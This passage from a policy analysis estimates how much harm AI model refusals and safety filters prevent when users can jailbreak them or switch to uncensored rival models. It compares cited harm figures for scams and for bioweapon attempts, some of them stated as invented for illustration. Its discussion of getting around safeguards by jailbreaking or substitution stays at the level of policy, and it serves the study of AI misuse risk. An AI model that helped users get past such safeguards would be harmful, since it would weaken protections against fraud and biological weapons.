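This describes jailbreaking better than a simple yes or no does, but the model has no term for switching to a rival, which would cap the delay. If a novice can find and learn to use an uncensored model in three days, a frontier lab's safeguards delay him by about three days plus whatever time he loses because that model is weaker, however hard the safeguards are to jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

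Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closer to the table above. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and ask how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add under different conditions of release:

| How people can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
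| Anyone can use it through an API | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it through an API | $0.32 billion |

Filters remove 42% of the harm in this model. That falls within the ranges above for both scams and exploits, but the agreement means little because the 42% follows from the researchers' assumptions about how well filters work, which they say nobody has measured. It also doesn't account for users who go elsewhere. If filters block 42% of the harm from scams and simple malware, and substitutes leave only 10% to 55% of that reduction in place, filters prevent between 4% and 23% of the harm overall.

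Anterola and colleagues also assume that filters hold back the most skilled attackers more than the least skilled, removing 55% of the harm from the most skilled and 40% from the least. The evidence on switching suggests the opposite, because skilled people find substitutes more easily. A filter might well catch a larger share of a state hacker's requests than of a petty fraudster's and still prevent a smaller share of the hacker's harm.

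Their figure for open weights is twice the one for an unfiltered API. The doubling covers everything that publishing the weights makes possible, including crimes by people whom no lab ever refused, so it is weak evidence of what happens when one person switches. If it did measure the relative harm of switching, q would be 2, and refusals would do more harm than good whenever more than half of the refused users switched.

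### Why a few attempts can outweigh the rest

The percentages don't show which refusals matter most, because they leave out the number of attempts and the harm from each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's refusals block a million scam requests and 20 serious attempts to make a biological weapon in one year. Answering each scam request would have caused $100 of harm on average. Helping with each weapon attempt would have added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic costing $1 trillion.

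- Scams would have cost 1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million. At the top of the range, refusals prevent 55% of this, or $55 million.
- Weapons would have cost 20 × 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $2 billion in expectation. At the bottom of the range, refusals prevent 10% of this, or $200 million.

The 20 weapons refusals prevent more than three times as much expected harm as the million scam refusals, even though people using substitutes would still cause 90% of the expected harm from weapons. The scam refusals would prevent more if the model's help raised the chance of an epidemic by less than about 1 in 36,000 per attempt.

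Published forecasts give some idea of the real figures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate for 2028, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if frontier models also had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA companies had to screen their orders.

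Experts expect those measures to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or 89%. This is slightly more than the best case for refusals in the table. But the package also includes screening, and it keeps frontier models closed, which removes the best substitutes. The 89% is therefore an estimate for refusals strongly supported by other measures.

A rise of 0.95 percentage points in the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people comes to 950 expected deaths a year. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, arrives at a figure about a hundred times higher. It estimates that publishing the weights of models that substantially help amateurs make bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with keeping the models closed behind good safeguards. (The author still thinks such releases would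 probably do more good than harm, because they would help research on keeping AI under human control.)

The two sources disagree less than it seems. The experts expected a bigger rise in the chance of an epidemic than the essay's "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". The essay's total is higher because it is based on pandemics like COVID-19, for which it gives a death toll of around 30 million, whereas the experts' forecast covered any epidemic that killed at least 100,000 people. If the epidemics in their forecast killed 10 million people on average, it would imply 95,000 deaths a year.

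Whether weapons outweigh scams depends on the assumed size of the epidemic. The essay values a life at $1 million to $10 million. At the minimum of 950 deaths, refusals that prevent 10% of the harm are worth roughly $0.1 billion to $1 billion a year. At the essay's death toll, they are worth $10 billion to $100 billion. High-volume crime such as phishing and common malware makes up $49.65 billion of the added harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to an unfiltered model. Under their assumptions, filters block about $20 billion of that. After accounting for users who switch to other models, filters would still prevent $2 billion to $11 billion.

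Refusals on scams are therefore worth more if the epidemic is the smallest the forecast covers, and refusals on weapons are almost certainly worth more if it resembles COVID-19. Both figures for weapons assume that a model gives amateurs substantial practical help. If no model can do that yet, refusing these requests prevents very little harm for now, whatever the switching rate.
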